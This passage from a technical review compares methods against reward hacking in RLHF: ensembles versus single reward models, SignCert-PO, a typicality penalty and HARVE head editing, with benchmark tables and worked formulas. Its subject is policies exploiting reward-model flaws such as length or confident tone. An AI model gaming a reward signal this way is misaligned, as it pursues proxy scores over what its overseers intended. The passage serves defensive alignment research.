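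Zhang and colleagues also mention averaging the weights of several reward models into one. Scoring then takes a single pass, but this still requires training every model, and it leaves no disagreement between models to penalize.

### Three small reward models or one larger one

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran something close to an equal-budget test. They trained policies with a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The ensemble had three reward models, each smaller than the single one so as to keep the total capacity under control, and it penalized disagreement as Coste and colleagues had done. A separate gold model compared each policy's answers with human-written ones. The last column shows the method that Ono and colleagues propose, which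 uses one reward model:

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Three smaller reward models | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
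| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

In summarization, dividing the budget among three reward models gave a worse policy every time than using it all for one. In instruction following, training against one reward model made the policy worse than it had been at the start, and the ensemble only kept it about as good. A training step took practically the same time with one reward model as with three smaller ones (7.5 seconds for the smallest policy and 10.7 or 10.8 seconds for the next size up).

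These results suggest that an ensemble is a poor choice if every member has to be smaller than the single reward model. They don't contradict the results of Coste and colleagues, whose five members were each as large as the single reward model, giving the ensemble five times as many parameters in total. Ono and colleagues note that larger members didn't help the Pythia 1B policy either, so size can't fully explain the result for that policy. Four of their ensemble's six results come from a single run, and it had three members, fewer than the four or five that Coste and colleagues recommended.

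Ono and colleagues compared only separate models. They did not test three heads on the full-size reward model, which is the important comparison for low-cost ensembles and would also have stayed within the budget without shrinking any member. Their results are therefore evidence against shrinking the members, but provide little evidence about sharing a trunk.

### Checking whether a response deserves reinforcement

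SignCert-PO works with a response's advantage, A, which is the gap between its score and its group's average in GRPO. If a flaw in the reward model gives the advantage the wrong sign, training moves the policy in the wrong direction. Ono and colleagues therefore calculate how far the head's weights would have to move to flip the sign:

Δ = |A| / ‖z − z̄‖

Here z is the response's feature vector and z̄ is the average for the group. The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution.

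Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 1, but one is 2 away from the group's average features and the other is 10 away. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. If ε is 0.2, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1. Training still reinforces the first response, though more weakly, and now discourages the second as strongly as it would otherwise have encouraged it.

The method chooses ε for each batch so that a fixed fraction of responses get a negative multiplier. In one experiment that fraction was 40%, which is drastic, but the method seems to work. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate of the methods tested in five of the six settings, and it took no longer per step than ordinary training. With the Pythia 1B policy, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own summaries stayed at around 60%, while under ordinary training it fell towards 50%. The method still needs a KL penalty, and when the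 penalty was only 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

The formula is closely related to the Bayesian linear head. Ono and colleagues show that replacing the distance in Δ with the Bayesian head's uncertainty gives the number of standard deviations between the advantage and zero. SignCert-PO in effect treats every direction in feature space as equally uncertain. This loses information about which features the preference data covered, but lets the method work with a downloaded reward model whose training data isn't available.

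It also shares the Bayesian head's weakness when a policy exaggerates a familiar feature. If a response differs from the group only in length, its advantage and distance grow in proportion as it gets longer, so Δ stays the same.

Ono and colleagues also tested AdvPO, an earlier method that estimates uncertainty from a single reward model's final features and its training data. It did better than the ensemble of three smaller reward models in four of the six settings. But it was slower, taking 10.9 seconds per step with the smallest policy, compared with 7.5 for the ensemble. This is some evidence that uncertainty estimates from one head can compete with separate reward models during reinforcement learning, at least when the separate models are small.

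### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, also keep a single reward model but add a smaller network, which they train to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the policy. Its predictions tend to be worse on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward. Training the smaller network requires prompts and the policy's own responses, but no preference labels.

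They tested the method with best-of-n on problems with known answers, which let them measure true accuracy instead of relying on a gold model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 solutions to each problem. The small network trained only on problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and the other two tests are harder. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512:

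| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5% | 81.3 → 80.3% | 82.6 → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5% | 13.6 → 11.9% | 12.3 → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7% | 22.9 → 22.1% | 18.5 → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the overoptimization and raised accuracy at 512 samples by almost 10 points. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical solution worked best. The reward model was evidently doing harm there, so the improvement reflects its weakness as much as the penalty's effectiveness. The penalty might help less with a stronger reward model.

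Yu and colleagues count two additional forward passes per response, one through the small network and one to obtain the features it has to predict. The reward model already computes those features while scoring, so only the pass through the small network should require extra computation. The small network also shouldn't be too accurate, because a network that predicts everything well can't distinguish unusual responses from typical ones. A lightweight version had nearly twice the prediction error of a full-sized one but reached 82.2% accuracy at 512 samples, compared with 80.2% for the full-sized version.

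Accuracy at 512 samples also depended on what the small network predicted. It reached 81.0% when Yu and colleagues had the network predict the reward model's features, but never exceeded 74.9% when they had it predict the features of a randomly initialized network.

They didn't compare their method with an ensemble because they think training several reward models takes too much computation. That objection applies to full ensembles, but five linear heads would add less computation than their own small network. Heads on one trunk can all overrate a strange response and give it similar scores, while the prediction error may still be large because the response is strange. But the prediction-error penalty also lowers the scores of good but unusual responses, and it can't detect bad ones that look ordinary.

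### Editing known flaws out of the head

The method that gives *HARVE* its name removes particular weaknesses from a reward model that is already trained. Liu and colleagues collect pairs of a good answer and a flawed one, sorted by type of flaw, and keep those where the reward model prefers the flawed answer. For each type, they average the differences between the two answers' final features, which gives a direction associated with that flaw. They then reduce the head's weights in those directions:

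w_new = w − α · P · w

where P projects the weights onto the space spanned by the directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the head's weights are 2 for accuracy and 1 for a confident tone, and the flaw lies entirely in the tone. With α at 1, the weights become 2 and 0. With α at 2.5, the highest value Liu and colleagues selected for any model, they become 2 and −1.5, so the reward model starts to penalize confidence.

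For each of the eight reward models, they edited out the three or four types of flaw on which it did worst. They report that the models then chose the good answer 21.1 percentage points more often on those types, and 13.7 points more often than after the better of two attempts at fine-tuning on the same pairs. A simple average of their results for the eight models gives a larger gain, about 24 points. They also write that all eight models improved on the other types of flaw, but their results show declines of 0.4 to 1.9 points for three models.

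On RM-Bench, a separate test of chat, code, mathematics and safety, seven of the eight models improved. The improvement isn't fully independent evidence, because Liu and colleagues chose the strength of each edit partly from RM-Bench performance. They didn't train a policy against an edited reward model or compare the edit with an ensemble in their main experiments.

The edit adds no computation when the reward model scores a response, so it fits easily within the compute budget of a multi-head ensemble. Linear heads on one trunk all use the same features, so a developer could apply the same projection to every head. This would help with errors that all the heads share, which their disagreement can't reveal. It would work only for flaws that someone has already noticed and collected examples of, and training a policy may expose new ones.
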